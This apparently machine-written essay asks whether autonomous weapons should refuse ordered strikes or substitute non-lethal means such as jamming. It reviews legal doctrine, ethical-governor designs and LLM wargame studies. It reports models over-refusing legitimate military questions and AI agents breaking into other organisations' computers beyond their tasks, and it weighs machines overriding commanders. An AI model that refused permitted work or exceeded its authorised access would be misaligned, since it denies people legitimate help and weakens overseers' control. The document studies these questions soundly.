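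A drone that jams a radar long enough for an aircraft to pass may have carried out its commander's order, depending on how she phrased it. American doctrine distinguishes between destroying a target, neutralising it and suppressing it, which means degrading it for a time. The standard definition of suppressing enemy air defences covers both destructive and disruptive means. Jamming therefore carries out an order to suppress the radar until the aircraft has passed, rather than substituting for it. If the commander orders the drone to destroy the radar, she has chosen the result as well as the target, and jamming does not carry out the order.

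Mission command may not extend to machines. It depends on trust between people who have trained together, and a good subordinate can often guess what the commander would say about a situation neither foresaw. The subordinate also reports the change of plan and answers for it afterwards. Software told to "protect the aircraft" has only that instruction and whatever its designers added.

Mission command therefore supports substitution when the commander has stated her purpose and accepted jamming as a way to achieve it. This arrangement is close to the pre-approved menu, with her purpose written into the menu's conditions. Mission command supports open discretion much less, because the drone would have to infer that she would have accepted jamming.

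### When soldiers must disobey

American military law gives soldiers only a narrow duty to refuse orders, though that duty may seem the natural model for a machine's refusal. The law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime, and a soldier who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order can plead the order as a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lieutenant William Calley could not rely on that defence for killing unarmed villagers at My Lai in 1968.

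The order to destroy the radar falls well short of that threshold. Even if the strike were disproportionate, its illegality would depend on a judgment about numbers of people and military value, so ordinary soldiers would not see it at once. A pilot who noticed the bystanders would more probably abort and report back. Few commanders would call that disobedience, because the order assumed facts that had changed.

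German law gives soldiers more room to refuse orders. They must not obey an order that would involve a crime, and they may ignore one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court went further and cleared Major Florian Pfaff, whom a lower court had demoted for refusing to work on a military software project that he feared would support the Iraq war. The court held that the constitution's protection of conscience can release a soldier from an order even when he cannot show that it is criminal, provided his refusal is a serious moral decision that he experiences as binding.

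Grimal and Pollard consider a similar range of grounds on which a machine might refuse an order. They separate manifestly unlawful orders from orders that otherwise breach the law of war or rules of engagement, and also ask about orders that are merely immoral. The American duty to disobey matches the first and narrowest ground, while the Pfaff judgment extends to the last and broadest. But the judgment is a poor precedent for a drone because it protects a person's own conscience, and a drone that refused on moral grounds would be applying somebody else's.

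All these rules cover refusing to act. Pfaff could decline the software work, but the judgment did not entitle him to start a different project instead. Likewise, a pilot who rightly refuses to drop a bomb needs separate authority, from his orders or his rules of engagement, before he may jam anything. The duty to disobey can support a machine that aborts or refuses a strike, but it cannot authorise the machine to do something else instead.

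### Defences that already choose between means

Some systems already in use help to choose between destructive and electronic means. The U.S. Navy's Ship Self-Defense System connects the radars of aircraft carriers and amphibious ships to missiles, guns and decoys. One of the decoys, Nulka, is a hovering rocket that transmits false radar echoes to lure an incoming missile away. The crew can set the software to recommend when to use each weapon or decoy, or to respond automatically. The captain is responsible for deciding how much to automate, and must do so in advance because an attack may leave only seconds to respond.

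The U.S. Army's LIDS counter-drone system combines radar and cameras with a jammer and small interceptors called Coyotes. Its command software puts the information on one display, and soldiers decide whether to jam a drone or launch an interceptor.

Officials higher up decide whether a unit may have such equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum Hegseth signed in September 2026 to speed up these approvals. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and officials must look for ways to approve radio spectrum requests faster. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memorandum doesn't change the existing rules on operational use.

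These defences show that software can match a threat to a jammer or an interceptor and that armed forces will accept its advice. They are weaker evidence for machine restraint, because their targets are usually missiles and drones with nobody on board and the crew wants the threat stopped by whatever means works. When the ship's software launches a decoy, it is not overruling an order to fire a missile.

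### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

Other public policies have the same gap. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American wording. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, but that requirement doesn't cover a system that stops itself or chooses a milder action.

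The UN talks have not produced rules to fill this gap, and the November 2026 review conference did not give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jamming could count as engaging a target under the expert group's draft definition of an autonomous weapon, since "engaging" does not imply an explosion, but the word "lethal" in the group's title suggests otherwise. The definition would cover a drone that can cancel a strike, but only because the drone can also carry one out.

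Cancellation fits more easily with what the group has already agreed. In 2023 its members accepted by consensus that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A drone that turns back at such a limit does what its state agreed to. But a drone that stays within every limit would comply whether it destroyed the radar as ordered or jammed it instead.

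## How could a machine be built to hold back or to substitute another action?

Engineers and lawyers have proposed several ways for a weapon to decline an ordered strike. Three designs are detailed enough to test against the radar case: Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, "minimally-just" AI, and a set of robot rules of engagement. All three apply explicit rules, whereas researchers can only discover what a language model will choose by testing it. Each design can stop a strike, but only Arkin's provides for a different action, and it leaves most of the details unspecified.

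### The ethical governor

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an "ethical governor" with money from the U.S. Army Research Office. It sits between a robot's control software and its weapons, so it can block any attack the software proposes. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype that ran in simulation.

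Its rules are either prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations to fire come only from the rules of engagement. As Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, explain, each rule includes a logical formula that the software can test. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, blocks an attack if the software has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The governor works through these steps:

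1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It tests the prohibitions. If the attack would break even one of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It tests the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires the attack, the governor blocks it.
4. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to neutralise the target with as little collateral damage as possible.
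5. If it finds an acceptable combination, the robot fires. Otherwise the robot holds fire and continues its mission.

Whenever the governor intervenes, it notifies the operator and the robot's planning software. The third step makes the governor stricter than the law of war, because the robot needs a positive reason to attack even a lawful target.

The search follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which attackers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them. In the prototype, the search starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would neutralise the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition and keeps the one that would do the least harm. If even that position would do too much harm given the target's importance, the search starts again with a less effective weapon. The software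 receives the target's importance as a number from one to five rather than working it out itself. It accepts no collateral damage for a target rated one and a high level for a target rated five.

In one simulated mission, loosely based on a real event, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The control software proposed an attack, as it did for every enemy it identified, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another mission, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release position that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi, so the design limits civilian deaths without ruling them out.

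The simulations gave the governor facts that a real drone would have to discover for itself. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues conceded that machines could not yet recognise targets accurately in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass people eventually. If the drone mistakes civilians for soldiers, every later step relies on that mistake.

The same research group designed an "ethical adaptor" that restricts a robot after it has done more harm than it predicted. After each attack, the software compares the damage it observes with its estimate and raises a running score, called "guilt", if the damage exceeds the estimate by too much. The robot loses each class of weapon when the score reaches that class's threshold. The most destructive classes have the lowest thresholds, so a drone would lose its bombs before its gun. At the maximum score, the robot can do only jobs such as reconnaissance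 until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the restriction and accepts responsibility. The score rises more slowly on important missions, so a drone would keep its bombs longest on the missions where commanders are most willing to accept civilian deaths.

It is unclear whether any armed force plans to use the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback from the Pentagon.

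### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much simpler safeguard. Their "minimally-just" AI looks only for a short list of protected things: symbols such as the red cross, sites such as hospitals, and signals of surrender. They would also like it to recognise people who are out of action, which is harder. The AI does not assess whether an attack is permissible overall.

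People choose the target through the normal military process and load the target data into the weapon. The weapon scans the area as it approaches. If it recognises a protected object or behaviour that the planners did not expect, it abandons the ordered strike, follows a failsafe instruction and logs the event for review. Otherwise it attacks. *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the proposal by Scholz and Galliott, describes this as the ability to "disobey a target order in favour of a failsafe specification". Scholz and Galliott say little about what the failsafe would be. For a missile already in flight, the failsafe would presumably have to include a harmless place to come down.

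Galliott and Scholz argue for such a short list on the grounds that complicated moral reasoning creates more opportunities for fatal errors, especially when interests conflict. They call Arkin's governor "maximally-just" and think it may do good in some circumstances but is not morally required. They also doubt that a small or disposable weapon could carry enough computing power for very advanced AI, which matters if the weapon loses contact with its operators. A simple suppressor could use existing technology and leave the rest of the decision to people. They want the suppressor to become a recommended standard in the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

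The simplicity limits what the software can protect. Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent disasters such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, but a passenger train displays no protective emblem and is not on the short list. Designers could add trains, and then buses and crowds, but each addition would make the software more like the complicated system that Galliott and Scholz wanted to avoid. The conference version also claims that minimally-just AI will "never" act to harm protected people, which can be true only if the software recognises them every time.

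### Robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard would have a machine check the order itself, whether it came from a person or another machine. Their robot rules of engagement divide the work between separate systems, each with one task:

1. The machine authenticates the order.
2. It checks whether the target is a military objective, whether civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. These checks keep running as the situation changes.
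3. It checks the order against other international law, military manuals and the state's own rules of engagement.
4. If the order passes, the machine does not interfere. If the order fails at any stage, the machine refuses it.

A machine can refuse an order in three ways. In a passive refusal, it tells the person who gave the order what is wrong and lets them give a similar one. In an active refusal, it rejects the order immediately but still allows similar orders. In a preventative refusal, it also stops anyone from issuing similar orders, which takes away some of the commander's future authority.

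In one of Grimal and Pollard's four scenarios, a fighter pilot in a dogfight decides to fire a missile at an enemy aircraft. The pilot's login authenticates the order, and the system verifies the target. The proportionality check may then detect something the pilot has missed because of bad weather or a navigational error, such as friendly troops or civilians whom falling debris could hit. If so, the aircraft could refuse passively or actively, but Grimal and Pollard see no need for a preventative refusal. If the order passes the legal checks, the fight may be moving too fast for the check against doctrine. They accept that this process might slightly increase the danger to the pilot.

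They suggest that the same checks might have detected the identification signal of Iran Air Flight 655 and kept the American warship USS Vincennes from shooting the airliner down in 1988. This is a good reason to have a machine double-check a target's identity, which is a question of fact, but it is weaker support for letting a machine decide whether civilian harm is excessive.

Because the design checks orders against doctrine, it covers more of them than the American duty to disobey, which applies only to manifestly unlawful orders. Grimal and Pollard hope the check would also expose orders given out of revenge or fear. Software could detect that an order conflicts with the rules of engagement, but that would not reliably reveal the commander's motive, since a vengeful commander can give a lawful order and a calm one can misread the rules.

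### Stopping a strike and replacing it

The table applies the designs to the drone that has lost its link and detected people beside the radar.

| Design | What it can do instead of the ordered strike | What it would do in the radar case |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Hold fire, change the weapon or release position, or in principle take another acceptable action | Look for a less harmful way to destroy the radar, and hold fire if there is none |
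| Minimally-just AI | Abort and follow a failsafe instruction | Strike, unless it recognises an unexpected protected symbol, protected site or surrender signal |
| Robot rules of engagement | Refuse passively, actively or preventatively | Refuse if the expected harm is excessive or another means would work as well |

Minimally-just AI would not protect ordinary civilians standing beside the radar. The robot rules of engagement would protect them better. Under these rules, a machine that finds an equally effective and less harmful means should intercept the order, then wait for more information or a new order. It does not use the other means itself, so it could conclude that the drone should jam the radar and still not jam it. With the link down, the warning could not reach the commander, so a passive refusal would achieve nothing beyond holding fire.

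The governor comes closest to substitution. As Arkin and colleagues describe it, the governor lets a proposed lethal action through unchanged if it is ethical, and otherwise replaces it with either no action or an ethically acceptable alternative. Their published algorithm can replace a large bomb with a smaller weapon or request that friendly forces capture an enemy who has surrendered, but it has no step for choosing a non-lethal alternative such as a jammer.

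To let a machine substitute jamming for an ordered strike, designers would have to give its software information on how often jamming works, how long it lasts, whom it might harm and what the commander wants to achieve. They would also need a rule for comparing jamming with the strike.

### The radar case in numbers

One simple rule is to choose the action with the fewest expected deaths. The following example uses only invented numbers to show how such a rule would behave.

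Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that four people are beside the radar. The software has to treat them as civilians, and if they are there, a strike kills three of them on average. The strike fails to disable the radar 5% of the time, and jamming fails 20% of the time. If the radar still works, the aircraft and its crew of two are lost half the time. Jamming itself causes 0.02 expected deaths, perhaps by disrupting an emergency radio channel.

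| Action | Expected deaths on the ground or from jamming | Expected deaths in the aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the radar | 0.6 × 3 = 1.80 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.05 | 1.85 |
| Jam the radar | 0.02 | 0.20 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Turn back | 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

Jamming is clearly the best option on these numbers. Turning back leads to more than four times as many expected deaths as jamming, though it may look like the cautious choice. The table leaves out the radar's crew, and counting them would make the strike look even worse.

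The ranking depends on how many people are in the aircraft. With *n* people aboard, the strike causes 1.80 + 0.025*n* expected deaths and jamming causes 0.02 + 0.1*n*, so the strike has the lower total when *n* is 24 or more. A drone following this rule would jam the radar to protect a small jet but strike it to protect a full transport aircraft, even if conditions on the ground were the same.

The choice also depends on the probability the drone assigns to people being present. With a crew of two, the strike has the lower total only if the probability that the four people are there is below about 6%. A poorly calibrated sensor could therefore reverse the choice without anyone noticing. It is also hard to measure how often jamming will fail against an enemy radar that nobody has been able to test.

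### Why legal proportionality is a different calculation

The legal rule of proportionality weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage, rather than adding up everyone's deaths. The aircraft's crew are not civilians, but their safety can be part of the military advantage. So can opening a route for later flights, which has no obvious equivalent in lives. A strike with 1.8 expected civilian deaths might be lawful if the radar protected the enemy's main base, and unlawful if the radar threatened one routine flight.

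"Excessive" also does not mean "greater than the number of lives saved". The law gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and commanders acting in good faith can disagree about the same attack.

Proportionality also does not require attackers to choose the best option from a list. If 30 soldiers were aboard the aircraft, the strike would have the lowest expected total, but the law of war would not oblige anyone to carry it out and might still forbid it because of the bystanders. The duty to take precautions does require attackers to compare the suitable means and identify which would harm civilians least. Under that duty, the 30 soldiers matter only in deciding whether jamming is good enough for the commander's purpose.

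Arkin's governor avoids part of this problem by taking the target's importance as an input and checking whether the expected damage is below the limit for that level. But somebody has already made the difficult judgements, rating the radar a three rather than a five and deciding how many deaths a three justifies. If circumstances change after the link fails, those judgements may no longer be right.

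### Why most vetoes could be mistaken

Grimal and Pollard suggest that a malfunction in a checking system matters less than one in a weapon, because the checking system cannot authorise force. But it can still block a lawful and necessary strike, and may do so often even if its detector is fairly accurate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that commanders order 1,000 strikes, of which 20 would endanger protected people. A detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It therefore vetoes 67 strikes, 18 correctly and 49 mistakenly, and misses two dangerous ones. It classifies 949 of the 1,000 strikes correctly, yet 73% of its vetoes are mistaken.

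Mistaken vetoes outnumber correct ones because dangerous strikes are rare. A small error rate among 980 harmless strikes produces more flags than a high success rate among 20 dangerous ones. If 200 of the 1,000 strikes endangered protected people, the same detector would make 180 correct vetoes and 40 mistaken ones, so only 18% of its vetoes would be mistaken. A detector could therefore be useful in a crowded city but wrong so often over open desert that crews might soon stop trusting it.

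Even the 73% figure makes the machine look better than it is. It counts every veto of a strike that endangers protected people as correct, although some of those strikes would be lawful because the expected harm is not excessive. Designers can reduce mistaken vetoes by raising the amount of evidence needed to flag a strike, but the detector will then usually miss more of the dangerous ones.

The detector may do more good than harm even if a high share of its vetoes are mistaken, because a correct veto may prevent much more harm than a mistaken one causes. The harm from a mistaken veto depends on what the machine does next. Suppose all 1,000 strikes resembled the radar case, with the four bystanders definitely present in 20 of them and absent in the rest.

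With nobody beside the radar, the strike causes 0.05 expected deaths, so a mistaken veto adds 0.95 expected deaths if the drone turns back but 0.17 if it jams. With the four people there, the strike causes 3.05 expected deaths, and a correct veto reduces that by 2.05 if the drone turns back or 2.83 if it jams. Compared with a drone that has no detector, one that could only turn back would cause about 10 more deaths over all 67 vetoes, and one that jammed instead would cause about 43 fewer.

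On these numbers, a detector that leads to more deaths in a machine that can only block a strike would save lives in one that can substitute another action. This is a serious argument for substitution, because designers can't expect a detector that never makes mistakes. But the argument holds only if the substitute works, since a jammer that nearly always failed would be little better than turning back.

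### False signals of protection

A machine that stops when it recognises a protective signal gives the enemy a reason to fake one. Fighters might display a red cross on an ammunition store, or alter an object's appearance so that the software misreads it. Damage or deliberate tampering could also stop the software from recognising a genuine emblem, which would endanger people who deserve protection.

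Galliott and Scholz reply that misusing a protective emblem is illegal and that the Red Cross could help to identify false ones. Their weapon would respond only to emblems that planners did not expect, so people could investigate a suspicious emblem in advance and tell the weapon to disregard it. Investigators could use the log to review what happened. They add that a humanitarian site would not attack the weapon's sensors.

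They also dispute how easily an enemy could fool the software. One research team altered road signs so that an image classifier misread stop signs as speed limit signs. Another team reported that standard detectors, which must first find a sign within a wider scene, still recognised the altered signs. Galliott and Scholz want designers to share code and images openly so that others can find and fix such weaknesses, but acknowledge that the question needs more research.

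These replies work best before the weapon is launched. A drone with no link cannot ask the Red Cross about an emblem it has just seen, so it must either trust the emblem and risk wrongly vetoing the strike or ignore it and risk hitting a hospital. Telling the weapon to disregard an expected emblem is also dangerous if the planners were wrong about it. The law's protection for medical sites depends on attackers respecting the emblem, so most designers would probably accept some successful deception to preserve that protection.

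### What no program can always decide

Even with better sensors and more honest enemies, a logical limit would remain. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) demonstrates it with four dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In the simplest, every option harms somebody. In another, you shoot a woman to stop her diverting the trolley towards some workers, but she was about to change her mind. In a third, she could not have diverted it anyway because the switch had rusted. People would do no better than machines in any of these cases, because either no right answer exists or nobody has the information to find it.

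The fourth dilemma is specific to computers. An engineer who may be a saboteur delivers software to control the switch, along with its complete source code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a train towards the workers, and otherwise release her. The robot has all the information that determines the right answer, but no program can find that answer in every such case.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program called Checker could always tell whether any given program would eventually stop. Another program, Contrary, could then take a program's code and use Checker to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own code. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When Contrary runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of Checker's prediction. Checker is wrong about at least this one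 program, so a perfect Checker cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues extend this result to the question of whether a program will ever carry out a particular instruction, such as moving the switch. No method can answer this for every program, even among programs that are certain to finish quickly. In their military example, a drone has to inspect the software of self-driving vehicles and use deadly force only if it finds malicious code.

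They admit that such cases may be rare and artificial. The theorem rules out a program that is right every time, but a program could still be right in nearly every case that matters. They also don't claim that a human inspector would do better. In the radar case, the drone can't determine for certain who is beside the radar or whether jamming will work. This is closer to the dilemma of the rusted switch, since the drone doesn't have to predict what an arbitrary program will do.

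The theorem matters more to the officials who review the drone's software. They cannot rely on a single tool to determine, for every weapon's code, whether it could ever fire at protected people. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. This is possible if programmers write the software with such a proof in mind. The researchers also fear that governments might cite the theorem to excuse a machine's crimes as mathematically unavoidable, and they would prefer that nobody developed lethal autonomous weapons.

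A proof of this kind could show that the drone never fires when its software has classified the people beside the radar as civilians, but not that the classification is correct or that the specification contains the right rules.

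## What do present AI systems choose when they can escalate or hold back?

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from vast amounts of text instead of following explicit rules like those in Arkin's governor. Researchers test its choices by putting it in charge of an imaginary state, offering it peaceful and violent actions, and recording which it picks.

Armed forces have reason to care about the results. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in simulated wars. Thunderforge helps planners and doesn't control drones, but a model that tends to recommend force could still leave a commander with few restrained options.

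These experiments show how readily models choose force when milder actions are available, and how easily that choice changes. They are indirect evidence about machine restraint, because no model receives an order to destroy a target along with a jammer it could use instead.

### From the first wargames to strikes on civilians

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, each scored for escalation from −2 for peaceful moves to 60 for nuclear attack. The researchers ran each simulation ten times, and every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common than violent ones, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes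 that most of the models occasionally made a violent or nuclear attack. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only model without further training on human ratings of its answers.

The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' choices. Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies.

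Drinkall adapted the code from the first of these studies to test which targets models would attack. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations. In each simulation, one model controlled all six states for 14 turns. The 30 possible actions included diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets, such as power stations that serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall used the death tolls of real attacks to estimate how many civilians each type of strike on a civilian or dual-use target would kill.

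All three models attacked some civilian targets, although they could also have chosen airbases and anti-aircraft missile sites. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Estimated deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a short test might have made the models look safer than they were. Drinkall's measures cover only civilian and dual-use strikes, so they do not show how often a model used a cyber operation when it could have bombed something.

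### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

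No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, the smallest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of all choices. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike or higher. This figure may overstate actual nuclear use, because Payne's scale ranks threats to destroy cities above limited strikes.

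GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It mostly held back in games without one, and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. Its highest action in a game rose from a median of 175 on the escalation scale (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening the enemy's cities and preparing a final strike). It reached all-out nuclear war twice, but only because random accidents in the game pushed some nuclear actions further up the scale. Gemini launched the only deliberate all-out attack, and Claude never launched one.

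The rules of the game explain part of this aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, so a side that conceded usually lost territory. The models were also told in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A person playing to win under those rules might not have conceded either. Escalation also depended on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even after 40 turns.

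Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Even so, the change in GPT-5.2 matters for the radar case, where the aircraft is due in minutes. A model that chose to jam the radar in tests without a deadline might choose to destroy it on the mission.

### The same question five times

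*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 questions to eight models five times each, for about 380,000 answers. The test had no opponents or territory. In half of the underlying scenarios, a state in a crisis could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The questions had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons.

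The rate ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. These results show far more restraint than Payne's, but Payne counted whole games, in which each side had many chances to escalate and could lose territory by holding back. A model's record in one setting is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in another.

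The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some variation is unsurprising because the researchers shuffled the options and allowed randomness in the output. But a commander could not plan around a drone that jammed a radar on one mission and bombed it on the next in identical conditions. Consistency would not be enough, because Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

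Models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the models may have reflected real differences between the countries' nuclear doctrines.

In a follow-up, models could reject the listed options and write their own. They did so in 40 of 136 answers across all the topics, but rarely invented something new. Most of the 40 combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Of the 12 that clearly differed from the same model's usual choice, eight were milder or more cooperative and four were more forceful. The sample is small, but this is the closest these studies come to testing open discretion.

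### How wording changes the choice

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of a game between a nuclear-armed country and an opponent that could not retaliate. The models chose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each of four languages, with the nuclear power losing, tied or already winning.

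When it was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When it was losing, the language made little difference. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

Touchent then gave Sonnet the scenario in which it was already winning, with an added instruction to write its analysis in a particular language. When the prompt was in English, Sonnet launched nuclear weapons in 93% of runs if told to write its analysis in English and 37% if told to write it in Japanese. Without the added instruction, it had launched in 40% of runs, so the instruction to write in English more than doubled the launch rate, though it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

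Moral vocabulary might be part of the explanation. In the original English runs where Sonnet was winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose output contained moral words and in 11 of the 17 whose output did not. Touchent cautions that this does not establish a cause, since the model produces the analysis and the decision together.

Users can also encourage restraint by changing the prompt or the model's settings. Elbaum and Panter (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025) reran part of the 2024 wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model, ten times for each setting. Telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Nearly eliminating randomness in its output cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. *Strategic Coercion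 Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, also finds that framing the situation in terms of norms strongly reduces escalation.

These results are less reassuring than they look. If fewer than 50 words can make a model hold back, a careless edit could undo the effect. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that their game does not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. It therefore cannot show whether a country's restraint was sensible or mistaken.

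### Refusing lawful military requests

Other tests measure whether models refuse to answer questions, which does not show whether they would hold back from using force. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how 31 public models answered 221 questions written by U.S. Army veterans. The questions were legitimate ones that soldiers commonly ask, but that an AI model might consider unsafe. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then judged whether the reply was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. Outright refusals ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Nova 2 Lite. Evasive answers added as much as 21.3%.

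Each refusal resembles a mistaken veto, because every request was legitimate. But the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the rates are a poor guide to how often models would refuse in ordinary military work. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and argue that such models should refuse nothing. On *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a separate set of military questions, refusal rates were far lower, at 1.7% for Qwen 3 Next and 1.1% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The refused questions tended to concern serious matters, such as when rules of engagement permit an attack or how to handle detainees.

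A model that refuses many questions may still readily choose violence in a game. Several of these studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Veterans' questions (FitzGerald and colleagues) | Refused 95.2% |
| Nuclear crisis without a deadline (Payne) | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Nuclear crisis with a deadline (Payne) | Reached that level in every game |
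| Last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate (Touchent) | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

Refusals also depend on wording. Touchent found that several of the nine models tested, Claude Sonnet in particular, would not answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

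A good test of machine restraint would need both lawful and unlawful orders. Drinkall describes a test by Mavi and colleagues (2025) that gives models unlawful targeting orders and treats refusal as a sign of respect for the law. A model that refused every order would get a perfect score on that test but the worst possible score on the veterans' questions.

### From text games to weapons

Text games like these give models a written description of the situation, so the games do not measure how well a drone would determine from its sensors whether the people beside the radar are civilians. Most autonomous weapons in service also do not run on language models and could behave quite differently.

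The experiments also do not establish that people would show more restraint. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) reports that human participants, like the models, chose more severe actions in the second round of a simulated crisis than in the first. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' recommendations.

Outside the games, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR reported in 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. A military system that replaced an ordered strike with a non-kinetic option without prior approval would also be departing from its instructions.

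The findings count most strongly against giving a language model open discretion, such as telling it to protect the aircraft and trusting it to find the least violent way. Anyone who wants to do this would have to show that the model's choice does not depend on a deadline, the language of the prompt or chance. Having the model choose from a fixed menu only partly solves this problem. The models in the nuclear benchmark had just five options in a crisis and still often gave different answers to the same question.

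The experiments do not weaken the case for restraint based on explicit rules. A drone programmed to abort whenever its detector reports civilians will respond to the same reading the same way each time. The detector may be wrong, but testers can measure its errors before launch.

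## Would machine restraint save lives or cost them?

A drone may reliably follow a bad rule. No armed force appears to have published records of machines declining ordered strikes, so both sides argue mainly from cases in which people held back or should have.

### Second chances

The simplest argument for restraint is that wrongly holding fire is easier to correct than wrongly striking. On 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile, believing the driver was preparing a bombing. He was an aid worker, and the missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force inspector later said the video showed a child two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer would have had to be looking for one. Software built only to look for children might have detected the child. If it had stopped the strike,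 the drone's crew could have kept following the car.

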